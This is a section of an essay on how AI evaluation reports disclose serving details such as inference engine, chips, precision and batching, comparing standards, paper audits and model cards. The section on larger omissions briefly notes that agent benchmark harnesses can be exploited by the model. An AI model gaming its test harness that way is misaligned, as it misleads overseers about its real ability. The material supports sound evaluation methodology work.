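*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a short card to accompany each model. The card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and each benchmark with its metric and prompting method. It has no field for inference engine, hardware, precision or batching, though a developer could put them in the footnotes.

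The example card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct gives a GSM8K score of 85.1, measured by exact match with eight worked examples in the prompt. Someone who reran the test with the same examples and got 83 could not tell from the card whether the engine was different.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for the chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports, covers matters such as the threat a test relates to, how the evaluators scored it, which model version they tested and how they tried to bring out its full ability. Eval Factsheets, also from 2025, is a questionnaire about the evaluation itself, including who made it, what it measures and how it works. One factsheet can cover hundreds of runs, so it is an awkward place to record the engine used in any one of them.

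Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, classify EvalCards, STREAM and Eval Factsheets as partial reporting frameworks with no schema for run data (a log of each run's prompts, answers, scores and configuration). Their own system takes its run data from Every Eval Ever and flags results that are hard to reproduce. The flag depends on five settings: temperature, top-p, the output limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. A result that reports all five can avoid the flag even if the engine that produced it is unknown.

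Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers. They kept their list short by giving fields only to items likely to appear in published work, because evaluators tend to abandon forms they can't fill in. This probably helps adoption, but it excludes the serving configuration because few people publish it, and without a field few people will think to do so.

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) covers systems that chain several steps, such as a search followed by an answer. After auditing 55 papers, Pattnayak and Bhatia listed the minimum files needed to reproduce an evaluation of such a system. The files include the prompts, the configuration of any judge model, a snapshot of the documents searched and a trace of the intermediate steps. A judge model also runs on an inference engine, so its configuration should include the engine and precision.

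### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators. The guide warns that hosts can differ in context length and quantization, and tells evaluators to "document the provider used and any known serving details". It also says that quantization, engine bugs and wrong chat templates can degrade answers, and that batching can make them vary at temperature 0, but it does not mention hardware.

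The word "known" weakens the request, since an evaluator who never asked the host about precision has nothing to document. A better rule would require evaluators to ask the host, which takes one email, and to record what it declines to disclose.

The guide's method for catching degraded serving also needs changing. It recommends comparing results on an exploratory set of only two to five questions with published scores. Suppose a model normally gets 80 per cent right and a faulty server lowers this to 70. On five questions, the healthy model gets three or fewer right 26 per cent of the time and the degraded one 47 per cent of the time, so a low score is weak evidence of a fault. The guide's larger tuning set, with 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, would work much better. On GPQA Diamond that is about 140 questions, and a ten-point drop would be roughly three standard errors.

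This comparison can bias results even with enough questions. An evaluator who looks for faults only when a score is below the developer's will correct low scores but not high ones, so independent results will drift towards the developer's figure or above it. Checking the serving configuration before seeing any scores avoids this.

The guide excludes jailbreak tests and only partly covers tests of agents, although both can depend on the serving configuration. Summaries may omit the request to report that configuration. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* advises readers to record "the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods used". An evaluator could easily take "settings" to mean only the temperature.

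The relevant US document, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, and describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The International Network's July guide links to this first draft for more detail on inference settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, opened comments on a separate document.

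Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices in the draft that are relevant to serving. Under these practices, evaluators should document their protocol settings, share details and data, and consider publishing results for each question. Another evaluator needs the per-question results to make a paired comparison of two engines.

The draft's statistical advice covers two of the three sources of variation described above, the random sampling of answers and the choice of questions. The draft also warns that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format or the task environment, which can shift scores randomly or systematically. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to test such factors deliberately, for example by rewording prompts and simulating server errors. An evaluator could add a second engine to the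 same experiment.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), recommends transparency by default. It asks for the model version and any other settings that could affect the results, such as temperature and prompts.

Of the existing checklists, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most closely tied to a law. The International Network notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The reproducibility requirement could reasonably cover the engine and precision, at least for tests where they change the result. Developers that sign the code send their model reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the office could receive these details without the public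 seeing them.

### The standards compared

In this table, "named" means the request mentions the setting. "Broad" means a wider request, such as one for "settings" or "reproducibility", can cover it. "No run log" follows the classification by Reuel and colleagues.

| Standard | Engine | Hardware | Precision | Batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist (2025) | Broad, if authors release code | Named | Broad, if authors release code | Broad, if authors release code |
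| MLPerf Inference | Named | Named | Named | Broad, through the scenario and code |
| STREAM | No run log | No run log | No run log | No run log |
| EvalCards | None | None | None | None |
| Eval Factsheets | No run log | No run log | No run log | No run log |
| Evaluation Cards, reproducibility flag | None | None | None | None |
| NIST AI 800-2, first draft | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| International Network | Broad | Broad | Named | Broad |
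| ISED | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| EU code of practice | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad |

A broad request rarely gets a specific answer. An evaluator who has never seen an engine change a score will not think of the engine as a setting. Adding "including the inference engine and number format" to the request would fix this.

The standards also differ in whether anyone has to follow them.

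| Standard | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors who submit to the conference | Reviewers see the answers, but "no" is not by itself a reason to reject a paper |
| MLPerf Inference | Companies that choose to submit results | Other submitters review the results, and MLCommons can audit them |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | The EU's AI Office |
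| NIST, International Network and ISED guidance | Nobody | Nobody |
| STREAM and the card formats | Nobody | Anyone can compare a report with them, and Evaluation Cards flags some gaps automatically |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out model evaluations and adversarial testing whether or not they sign. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. The standard with the most legal force is therefore one of the least specific about how models are served. The most specific standard applies only to companies that want to publicise their speed.

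### Trade secrets

Companies that sell access to closed models compete on price, and a full serving configuration reveals a lot about their costs. As an invented example, suppose a report disclosed that a model runs on eight chips and produces 6,000 tokens per second across all users. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a rival can calculate that the machine costs $24 an hour and produces 21.6 million tokens in that time, or about $1.11 per million tokens. Batch sizes would help a rival estimate the speed, and an unusual number format or draft model could reveal the results of months of engineering.

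Total speed is the most sensitive number in that calculation, but it matters to a score only when the test has a time limit, so an evaluation report can otherwise leave it out. The chip family and the number format of the weights reveal much less. Companies sometimes publish these facts when it suits them, as Anthropic did when it explained its 2025 faults.

The objection also fails for most tests of open-weight models, since a university or government institute running vLLM has no commercial service to protect. It is strongest for the batch settings and speculative decoding of a closed commercial service, which a developer could reasonably leave out of a public report and still show to an auditor.

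### Help for attackers

An attacker who knows the exact engine version a server runs can try that version's known security flaws. Separate results for each engine could also help people misuse an open-weight model by showing which engine lets the most jailbreaks through. ISED advises evaluators to omit from public reports any details of a test's protocol that could help malicious actors misuse a model.

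The same post lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical information, insights from adversarial testing, and test questions that might end up in training data. Serving details are not on the list. Jailbreak results broken down by engine might count as an insight from adversarial testing, but the fact that a mathematics test ran in BF16 would not.

An evaluator can avoid most of the problem with publishing an exact version by waiting until the operator has updated the server, or by running the test on machines that the public can't reach. An attacker who has the weights can look for the weakest engine by trying several in an afternoon. Developers and hosts gain more from the information than attackers do, because they can use it to fix a faulty template or warn users about a default.

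### Settings that change within weeks

Developers often release new versions of inference engines, and hosts change their servers without notice. By the time a paper appears, the configuration it describes may no longer exist. A careful description of how a service behaved during testing could mislead a reader who wants to know how it behaves today.

But a record of the configuration stays accurate after the settings change, because it describes a past run. Readers need that record to investigate why a new result disagrees with an old one. For open-weight models, a container image can preserve an old engine for years, though the matching chip may be harder to find. Frequent changes to the settings are a reason to date both the record and each score.

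Readers who care about the current service need the developer to announce changes that could affect scores, such as a new number format, and to rerun a few tests after each one. OpenAI did something close to this when it fixed a bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and told customers to repeat their image evaluations.

### Closed weights

Outsiders can't load a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into vLLM. If the model is reported to have run in FP8 on a particular chip, they can't confirm this, rerun the test with those settings, or change one of them. A long list of settings might also make a result look more reproducible than it is.

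This is a good argument against asking closed developers for a full public run record. It is weaker against asking for the main facts, because readers can use those to compare scores even without the model's weights. Suppose a developer reports that its new model beats the old one by 1.5 points, and that it tested the old model in BF16 and the new one in a 4-bit format. The change of format could have hidden part of the gain. If the formats were reversed, the change could have created the gain.

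Customers also want to know whether the developer tested the model it sells. Some outsiders, such as government institutes and testing companies under contract, do get special access. They can ask whether the endpoint they received has the same precision as the public one, but only if the developer's report gives them something to compare it with.

### The burden on small teams

Two students with one GPU may spend more time filling in a checklist than running the experiment. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work between teams and produce documents that nobody can compare. They add that evaluators have not widely adopted such documentation in the past. Dhar and colleagues make "easy to write" a design goal for their card. The International Network calls it an open question which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

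The work involved depends heavily on what the form asks for. Saving the launch command and the engine's startup log takes a few minutes, and a harness could do it automatically. Reporting the engine, version, chip and number format takes one sentence. Measuring how far the score moves between configurations takes the most work, because the evaluator has to run the test again and may need other hardware.

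Every team can name its configuration, but only results that support an important decision need a measured spread. ISED similarly recommends that disclosure be proportionate to the risk and impact of the system. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises French advice that teams with limited resources first establish what decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision. If a safety limit is 50 per cent, testing on a second engine is unlikely to change the decision about a model that scores 5 per cent, but it might for one that scores 48 per cent.

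Small teams can also benefit. Hidden engine defaults can lower an open-weight model's score by more than ten points, and a team that checks the prompt tokens for its report may find such a fault before publishing.

### Larger omissions

A complete record of the serving configuration doesn't fix a bad test. Steunebrink says in *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) that audits of agent benchmarks often find incomplete answer checks, harnesses that a model can exploit, test questions in the training data and missing statistical tests. Any of these can make a score meaningless. An evaluator with one free day would usually do better to read the model's transcripts than to compare attention backends.

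Evidence on ordinary settings supports the same conclusion. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports running OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw variation in the same range when it kept the implementation fixed. For a score in the middle of that range, the standard error on 198 questions is about three points, which is larger than many serving effects.

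Basic settings are missing too. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in a database of about 102,000 results lacked at least one of the minimum fields needed to reproduce a result. Knowing the driver version is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the temperature or the output limit.

The objectors are right that evaluators should fix the scoring rule, report the prompt and output limit, and read the transcripts before they worry about CUDA graphs. That doesn't justify leaving out the engine and precision, since one sentence about them takes no time away from the other work. Reporting them also makes the larger problems easier to find, because readers can rule out the smaller ones. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than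 their 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell which of these differences come from faulty tests and which come from different servers.

The serving configuration can matter as much as the prompt when a benchmark is short, a comparison is close, or an open-weight model runs on an unfamiliar engine.

### Partial and confidential disclosure

The objections about secrets, attackers and closed weights all concern a full public record from a company that sells a service. Such a company can still disclose something useful through four arrangements, which a report can combine.

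**A statement that the configurations match.** The developer states that it tested the model as it released it. This answers the question that customers and regulators care about most, and it gives away no engineering. A vague statement is worth little, though, because "the same model" might refer only to the weights. An invented example shows the detail needed:

> We ran these tests on 3 November 2026 on the standard API service, with the weights, number formats, engine build and safeguards that customers received on that date. We did not test the faster service tier, which uses a different number format. We will list later changes to the number formats on this page.

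The second sentence matters because a company may run several configurations of one model at once. Developers may test a model before they have finished preparing it for release, so they would often have to admit that the tested and released versions don't match. They could then run a few hundred questions on both versions and publish the paired difference. Outsiders can't directly verify a claim that the versions match, but a precise false claim is riskier for a company than silence, because employees, auditors or a regulator could later expose it.

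**Coarse categories.** A developer can describe each setting by type instead of in full. The categories below are one possible set.

| Setting | Possible categories | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Public release, modified public release, in-house | Whether known defaults and bugs might apply |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPU, AMD GPU, TPU, other, mixed | Whether the model ran on more than one kind of chip |
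| Weights and cache | 16 bits or more, 8 bits, fewer than 8 bits | Roughly how large a loss from quantization to allow for |
| Batching | One request at a time, ordinary, batch-invariant | Whether other requests could change the answers |

The row on number formats is the most valuable. FP8 weights usually reduce accuracy less than 4-bit weights do, so a reader who knows the category can choose a much smaller allowance. Categories are too coarse when a detail within one causes the difference in scores. A reader told only "public release" would not have learned about Ollama's repetition penalty, and two 4-bit formats can lose different amounts of accuracy. Categories are a reasonable compromise for a closed service but a poor one for an open-weight model, because its evaluators can give the full settings.

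A developer can run the test on several of its own setups and publish only how far apart the scores were, without disclosing the configurations. Readers of a closed model's score may find this more useful than the names of the engine and chip, because they can see directly how much the setup affects the score.

A developer that reports the spread in scores between setups also has to report how many setups it tried. If scores vary between setups with a standard deviation *σ* and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.13*σ* for two setups, 2.06*σ* for four and 2.53*σ* for six. With *σ* = 1.7 points, as for Qwen3 4B on GPQA, that gives 1.9, 3.5 and 4.3 points. A developer that tried two setups would therefore report, on average, less than half the spread of one that tried six with the same model.

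A developer could also make the spread small by choosing nearly identical setups, such as two servers with the same chip and engine. The report should state which kinds of setting differed, for instance "two kinds of chip and two number formats". If the developer commits to the list of setups before it sees the scores, it can't later drop one with an inconvenient score.

With a **confidential annex**, the developer gives the full run record to an auditor or regulator but keeps it out of the public report. ISED's post supports tailoring the level of detail to the audience, with some for the public, more for trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and detailed findings for the developer. In the EU, the annex could be part of the model report that goes to the AI Office.

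The public can still get a partial guarantee from a hash. The developer hashes the record together with a long random string and prints the hash in the public report. Later it gives the record and the string to the auditor, who computes the hash again. If the developer has altered the record in the meantime, the hashes will differ.

The random string prevents a rival from guessing the record. A short record with 5 possible engines, 6 chips, 4 number formats and 20 batch limits has only 2,400 versions. Without the string, the rival could hash them all in under a second and see which one matches.

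The hash proves only that the record has not changed. To find out whether the record was true, the auditor has to compare it with the server's startup logs, or rerun some of the questions on the described setup and check how many results agree. Few organisations outside the large developers have both the expertise and the access to do this. An annex that nobody reads adds little to the public statement, so the report should include the name of the body that received it and whether that body checked it.

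## What research papers disclose

Most of these checklists have no item for the inference engine, and many research papers omit it. Pape and colleagues conducted the largest survey, of more than 35,000 papers, alongside their engine experiments. Smaller audits cover benchmark papers, security papers and multi-step systems. All of them show large gaps in reporting, but none covered all four of engine, hardware, precision and batching.

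### A survey of 35,000 papers

Pape and colleagues collected the papers that five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) accepted from 2023 to 2025. They searched these for terms such as "LLM", "Transformer" or "Llama", then used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to judge from the full text of each match whether its authors had run an open-weight text model themselves. They instructed it to reject papers whose authors used only closed models, gave the model images or audio, or analysed text someone else had generated. This left 9,018 papers.

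The survey describes these as papers with local inference, but under the instructions a paper also qualified if its authors called an open-weight model through a hosting company's API. Some of the 9,018 teams may therefore not have known which engine or chips ran their model.

Qwen3-235B next searched each paper for the name of an engine and a link to its code. It found a code or project link in 6,761 papers (75.0 per cent). If the link led directly to GitHub, a program checked the repository for a file describing the software environment, such as requirements.txt or a Dockerfile. Pape and colleagues used the results to define four tiers of reproducibility. The counts below treat 460 papers as having no code because their GitHub repositories had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation.

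| Tier | What the reader gets | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No engine name and no code | 1,717 | 19% |
| 1 | Engine name, no code | 1,000 | 11% |
| 2 | Code, no dependency file | 1,778 | 20% |
| 3 | Code and a dependency file | 3,860 | 43% |
| None assigned | A link to somewhere other than a GitHub repository | 663 | 7% |

The survey found a dependency file at about 63 per cent of its 6,098 GitHub links, but 460 of those links had no code. Among the repositories with code, the share was 68 per cent.

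Of the 2,257 papers with no link, 820 (36 per cent) named the engine. Hugging Face transformers accounted for 322 of these and vLLM for 150, while 98 papers described their own PyTorch code. Of the 460 papers with unusable repositories, 39 per cent named the engine.

The 36 per cent of papers that name their engine is not a share of all the papers, because Pape and colleagues give no such figure for those with working code, which are the majority. The share among those could be higher, because authors who share code may be more careful in general, or lower, because they may feel less need to describe the software in the text.

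The test for naming an engine was also lenient. A paper passed with "We used vLLM" and no version. Under the instructions, a general mention of Hugging Face counted as transformers, and a hosting company or router counted as an engine. The share of papers that name both an engine and its version must be lower, but the survey doesn't measure it.

### Why a dependency file is not enough

Tier 3 sounds like full disclosure, but a paper can reach it with very little. This invented requirements.txt would qualify:

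```
torch
transformers>=4.40
vllm
```

It doesn't specify exact versions or show whether the authors generated their answers with transformers or vLLM. Some of the other accepted files contain even less. The program looked for 29 file names, including Makefile and package.json, and a repository could have either of those without listing any Python packages.

Exact version numbers would identify only the software. The same packages run on many kinds of GPU and with many precision and batching settings, so the file can't show which were used. A launch script elsewhere in the repository may record some of these details, but the survey did not cover launch scripts. NeurIPS asks authors for their processor type, so its papers may name the chip more often than the engine, but the survey collected no hardware data to confirm this.

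### How reliable the classifier was

Pape and colleagues checked the language model's output by hand for 50 papers at each of three stages. They agreed with it on relevance for 88 per cent of papers, on code links for 96 per cent and on engine names for 94 per cent.

With only 50 papers per stage, these rates are rough. The 95 per cent interval is about 76 to 94 per cent for relevance and about 84 to 98 per cent for engine names. Only about a quarter of the 35,000 papers counted as relevant, so if the 50 came from the whole collection, a classifier that rejected every paper would have been right about 74 per cent of the time, which makes the relevance rate less impressive.

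At the relevance stage, most of the model's errors were missed papers that used little-known models or mentioned them only in an appendix, so 9,018 is probably an undercount. At the engine stage, most were low-level kernel libraries counted as engines, which makes the 36 per cent slightly too high. The model both overcounted and undercounted code links, because it sometimes counted a promise to release code as a link and sometimes missed a link that the PDF reader had failed to extract.

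These errors are too small to overturn the main result. Even if the true share were ten points higher, more than half of the papers without code would still not disclose the engine.

### Twelve benchmark papers

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined far fewer papers, but more closely. They began after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still couldn't tell which score to cite.

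They audited eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and four that introduced older question-and-answer benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MMLU. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields:

- **Benchmark identity.** The version, the subset of tasks and the grader.
- **Harness.** The agent's prompts, tools, stopping rule and sandbox image. This field does not apply to the four older benchmarks.
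- **Inference settings.** The model, engine, sampling settings, seed, run date and number of attempts.
- **Cost.** Tokens, tool calls, running time and money.
- **Failures.** A count of each type of failure.

The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones. Only the inference field covers the engine, and none of the five fields covers chips, precision or batching. The container digest in the harness field is for the sandbox where the agent works, which is usually separate from the server that runs the model. The running time in the cost field depends on the engine but doesn't identify it.

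The agent papers scored slightly higher than the older ones on the inference field, 0.56 against 0.50. The overall gap therefore comes from other omissions, especially cost, which none of the eight agent papers reported.

A paper can receive full marks for inference settings without naming its engine. AgentBench, which tests agents in eight environments, received 1.0 for stating a temperature of 0 and running each task once, although it did not name the engine for its open-weight models. SWE-bench also stated greedy decoding and one attempt per problem, but it received 0.5 because it did not name its engine. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the AgentBench score was a borderline call.

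A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and the pair estimate that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Changing three scores by half a point each would move the agent average by about 0.04 or the older benchmarks' average by about 0.09, too little to close the 0.28 gap between them. The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load, so the auditor worked from their abstracts and GitHub pages and may have missed details in the full text.

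The choice of papers is a larger limitation. The audit covered well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, and a team reporting a new model's score on SWE-bench today may disclose more or less than the benchmark's creators did. The two auditors call their work a pilot and suggest repeating it with 50 to 100 papers and a second rater.

They found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that automatic logging would help more than stricter peer review. They supply small patches that make two agent harnesses write a record after each run. Their sample record covers the engine but, like the audit, not chips, precision or batching.

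### Pipelines and security papers

Pattnayak and Bhatia's audit, which led to their ReproEvalCard, covers 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that chain several steps. Of these papers, 75 per cent lacked controls on randomness, such as seeds, and 61 per cent lacked intermediate traces. Neither figure measures whether the papers reported how the models were served, including the inference engine. Without traces, differences between engines are harder to investigate because readers can't see at which step two runs diverged.

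*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found "model ambiguity" in 73.6 per cent of the papers it covered, making it the most common problem in the review. The term covers missing details such as the model's version, snapshot or quantization, so the figure doesn't show how many papers failed to report quantization in particular.

### What a reader can rebuild

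The SWE-bench paper gives typically little detail: "We simply use greedy decoding for all models." This applies to three closed models and SWE-Llama, an open-weight model that the SWE-bench team trained. The paper also notes that each model wrote one patch per problem, so readers know how the models chose tokens and how many attempts they had. It doesn't name the inference engine used for SWE-Llama. The four NVIDIA A100s it mentions were used for training, though a skimming reader could easily mistake them for the test hardware. For the closed models, the paper doesn't give the date they were run.

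*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) states in one phrase that its experiments used BF16 precision and a batch size of one on H100 GPUs. It also warns that its speed and memory figures may not hold on other hardware or serving software, and discloses that one combined table includes results from a follow-up run with different software versions.

Three other papers from 2026 go further, each with different strengths.

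| Setting | Singh and Vempati (local models) | Larni and colleagues | Hossen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Ollama 0.31.1 | Named for each model, no versions | Transformers 4.57.6 |
| Model file | Ollama tag | Model name | Revision hash in every result row |
| Hardware | Full description of one workstation | Two L40 GPUs, with the split for models on vLLM | One or two T4 GPUs |
| Precision | Format for each model, where captured | Format for each model, with one gap | Format in every result row |
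| Batching | Not in the setup section | Parallel requests, number not given | One at a time |

In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested how well models write input for particle-physics software. They ran 30 models on one office workstation and another 12 through hosted services. Every local model whose details they captured used the 4-bit format Q4_K_M, except OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which used MXFP4. The workstation's GPU has only 4 GB of memory, so the larger models ran mostly on the CPU, and a report that named only the GPU would have misled readers.

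Someone with a similar machine could install the same Ollama version and come close to the original setup. But Singh and Vempati describe the local models' settings as the "default serving configuration", so the reader has to look up what Ollama 0.31.1 and each model's own file set by default, including any repetition penalty.

One paper compares a local copy of Llama 3.3 70B with a copy hosted on GitHub Models. The local copy passed 14 of 28 tasks with a mean score of 0.782, and the hosted copy passed 16 with a mean of 0.812. In five local repeats, the number of passes ranged from 13 to 16 and the mean score from 0.770 to 0.796. Chance could therefore explain the difference in passes, but the hosted mean was higher than in any local repeat. The local copy's 4-bit format may have slightly reduced its accuracy, but the paper doesn't give the host's precision, so readers can't test that explanation.

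The SyntaxBench paper, by Larni and colleagues, names an engine for every model and a precision for all but one. It also describes the machine, which had two 48 GB L40 GPUs and CUDA 12.4. The appendix gives a repetition penalty of 1.0 for every model. If Ollama applied that setting, its usual penalty can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, the model at the top of the paper's table.

Larni and colleagues name the engine they used for each model but not its version. For Nemotron-Cascade-2, they give the file format, GGUF, but not the number of bits, and a GGUF file can hold anything from 16-bit weights to heavily quantized ones. The harness sent requests in parallel, but the paper doesn't report how many at once. The main text refers readers to an appendix for two engine settings, seq_len and num_seq, but the appendix doesn't list them. Larni and colleagues promise to release a record of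 each run, including the engine version, with their code.

Until they do, the paper would be in Tier 1 of the survey by Pape and colleagues, because a promise of code without a link doesn't count. A paper with the three-line requirements file above would be in Tier 3, although its readers would know much less about how the models ran than readers of the first paper. The tiers measure whether readers can get the code and install the software it needs, so they are a poor guide to how well a paper describes its serving configuration.

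Hossen and colleagues give enough detail for the closest rerun of the three. Besides the settings in the table, they list the versions of PyTorch, CUDA and three other libraries, and they state that they turned the KV cache off. They also give the number format in each result row. Readers could not tell the precision from the code alone, because the software could choose BF16 automatically on chips that support it. The format also shows readers which Gemma 3 4B results came from the FP32 reruns described earlier.

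Their experiment was also easier to document than most. The software compared the logits of the possible answer labels instead of having the models generate text, so a rounding difference on one question could not grow over thousands of tokens. The environment table still leaves out the GPU driver, and the setup description leaves out the attention kernels. Someone who got a slightly different score would have to check those first.

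## What developers' and governments' test reports disclose

Companies describe their tests of a new model in a system card or model card, and some government institutes publish their own assessments. These documents have much more room than a conference paper. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Digital Applied (2026), so a sentence about the engine and number format would fit easily.

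The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has disclosed the chips and number format it used to obtain its scores for one Chinese model. It explained why it chose that format but did not name the inference engine. Developers' documents also mention chips and software, but some of these details are unrelated to how the developer obtained the scores.

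### Chips and software that did not serve the model

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes large clusters of TPUs as training hardware and names JAX and ML Pathways as training software. These details don't identify the setup behind the scores, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, in a lower precision.

Other details are meant for customers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a hosted model, states that the model has no required hardware or software. This means that customers need no special equipment to call the API, though Google's own servers need both hardware and software to run the model.

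For open-weight models, the equivalent is a launch command. The Hugging Face page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* includes one for SGLang, with a container tagged "latest" and a sample request that asks the model to continue "Once upon a time,". The command is a quick way to start the model, but it doesn't establish that Google ran its benchmarks on SGLang, and the "latest" tag doesn't fix the engine's version.

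In the most confusing case, the chips named in a report affected a score but could be mistaken for the ones that served the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results on PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve a small model by training it further. According to the notes to the benchmark table, Moonshot averaged three runs "on H20 GPUs (instead of H100 in the official setting)". The H20s must be the machines on which the agents did their training work, because Moonshot describes its runs of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, and it doesn't have the weights of either model.

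This table sorts such statements by what they describe. The last two rows come from documents discussed below.

| Document | Statement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways" | Training only |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | "There is no required hardware or software to use the model" | Customers' use |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 31B | SGLang command with the "latest" container | Recommended use |
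| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | "averaged over three runs on H20 GPUs" | Reported scores, but the agents' machines |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Deep Think | "All results are run with the default sampling settings unless indicated otherwise" | Reported scores, but sampling |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | "without the additional safeguards we apply in production" | Reported scores, and a difference from the public service |

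### Tables that combine several companies' servers

Google DeepMind keeps the details of its evaluations on separate methodology pages. One of them, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, reports that the model had one attempt per question unless otherwise specified, and that the company averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. Both facts help a reader judge how much a score might vary between runs on Google's own setup.

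Google took most of the scores for other companies' models from those companies' own reports. A table with Gemini, Claude and GPT models therefore contains results from at least three serving configurations, chosen by three companies. Even if Google published its engine, chips and precision, a reader would know the setup only for the Gemini scores.

This is often the only practical choice, since Google can't run Claude on its own engine. The alternative is to test every model through its public API, which at least keeps the harness and scoring the same. The serving configurations differ under either approach, so a lead of a point or two in such a table is weak evidence that one model is better.

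Moonshot's PostTrainBench results also mix hardware. Moonshot ran three models on H20s and copied the official scores of three others (GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8), whose agents had H100s. The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. If the agents had a fixed time for training, the three models Moonshot ran, including its own, were at a disadvantage. Moonshot gave readers enough information to notice this.

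### Whether the tested model is the one customers get

Developers can serve the same weights to different customers with different safeguards, and this can change a score more than the choice of chip. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Someone who tries to reproduce a Mythos biology score using Fable may find that the safeguards block many of the answers.

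Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. A report on a timed agent test should therefore name the mode.

Anthropic sometimes states that the model it tested had a different setup from the public one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company notes that it tested the model's behaviour as an agent in coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. For a simulated influence campaign, it tested a variant with reduced safety training. These choices make sense when the aim is to find out what the weights can do, but they also mean that a customer's refusal rate could be quite different from the one in the card.

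Some services send a blocked request to another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had instead answered roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis kept those answers, so its score for Fable 5 combines answers from both models. Another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the fallback answers.

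If a share *f* of tasks goes to the fallback model, and that model's accuracy on those tasks is *g* points lower, the overall score falls by *f* × *g* points. For example, if *f* is 8 per cent and *g* is 25 points, the score falls by 2 points. Moonshot reports that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks" in one of its comparisons, where the same 25-point gap would lower the score by almost 9 points. Moonshot acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's result.

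The software around the model can also cause problems in a developer's test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer system card on an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. The teams reported significant operational issues, which Anthropic attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability.

### Corrections after publication

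A report can describe a test incorrectly even if the test was run properly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and listed several corrections two days later. Figures in three sections had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The original version also gave "max effort" as the setting for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a test based on running a simulated business. The correct setting was "high effort", so anyone trying to reproduce the score from the original version would have used the wrong one.

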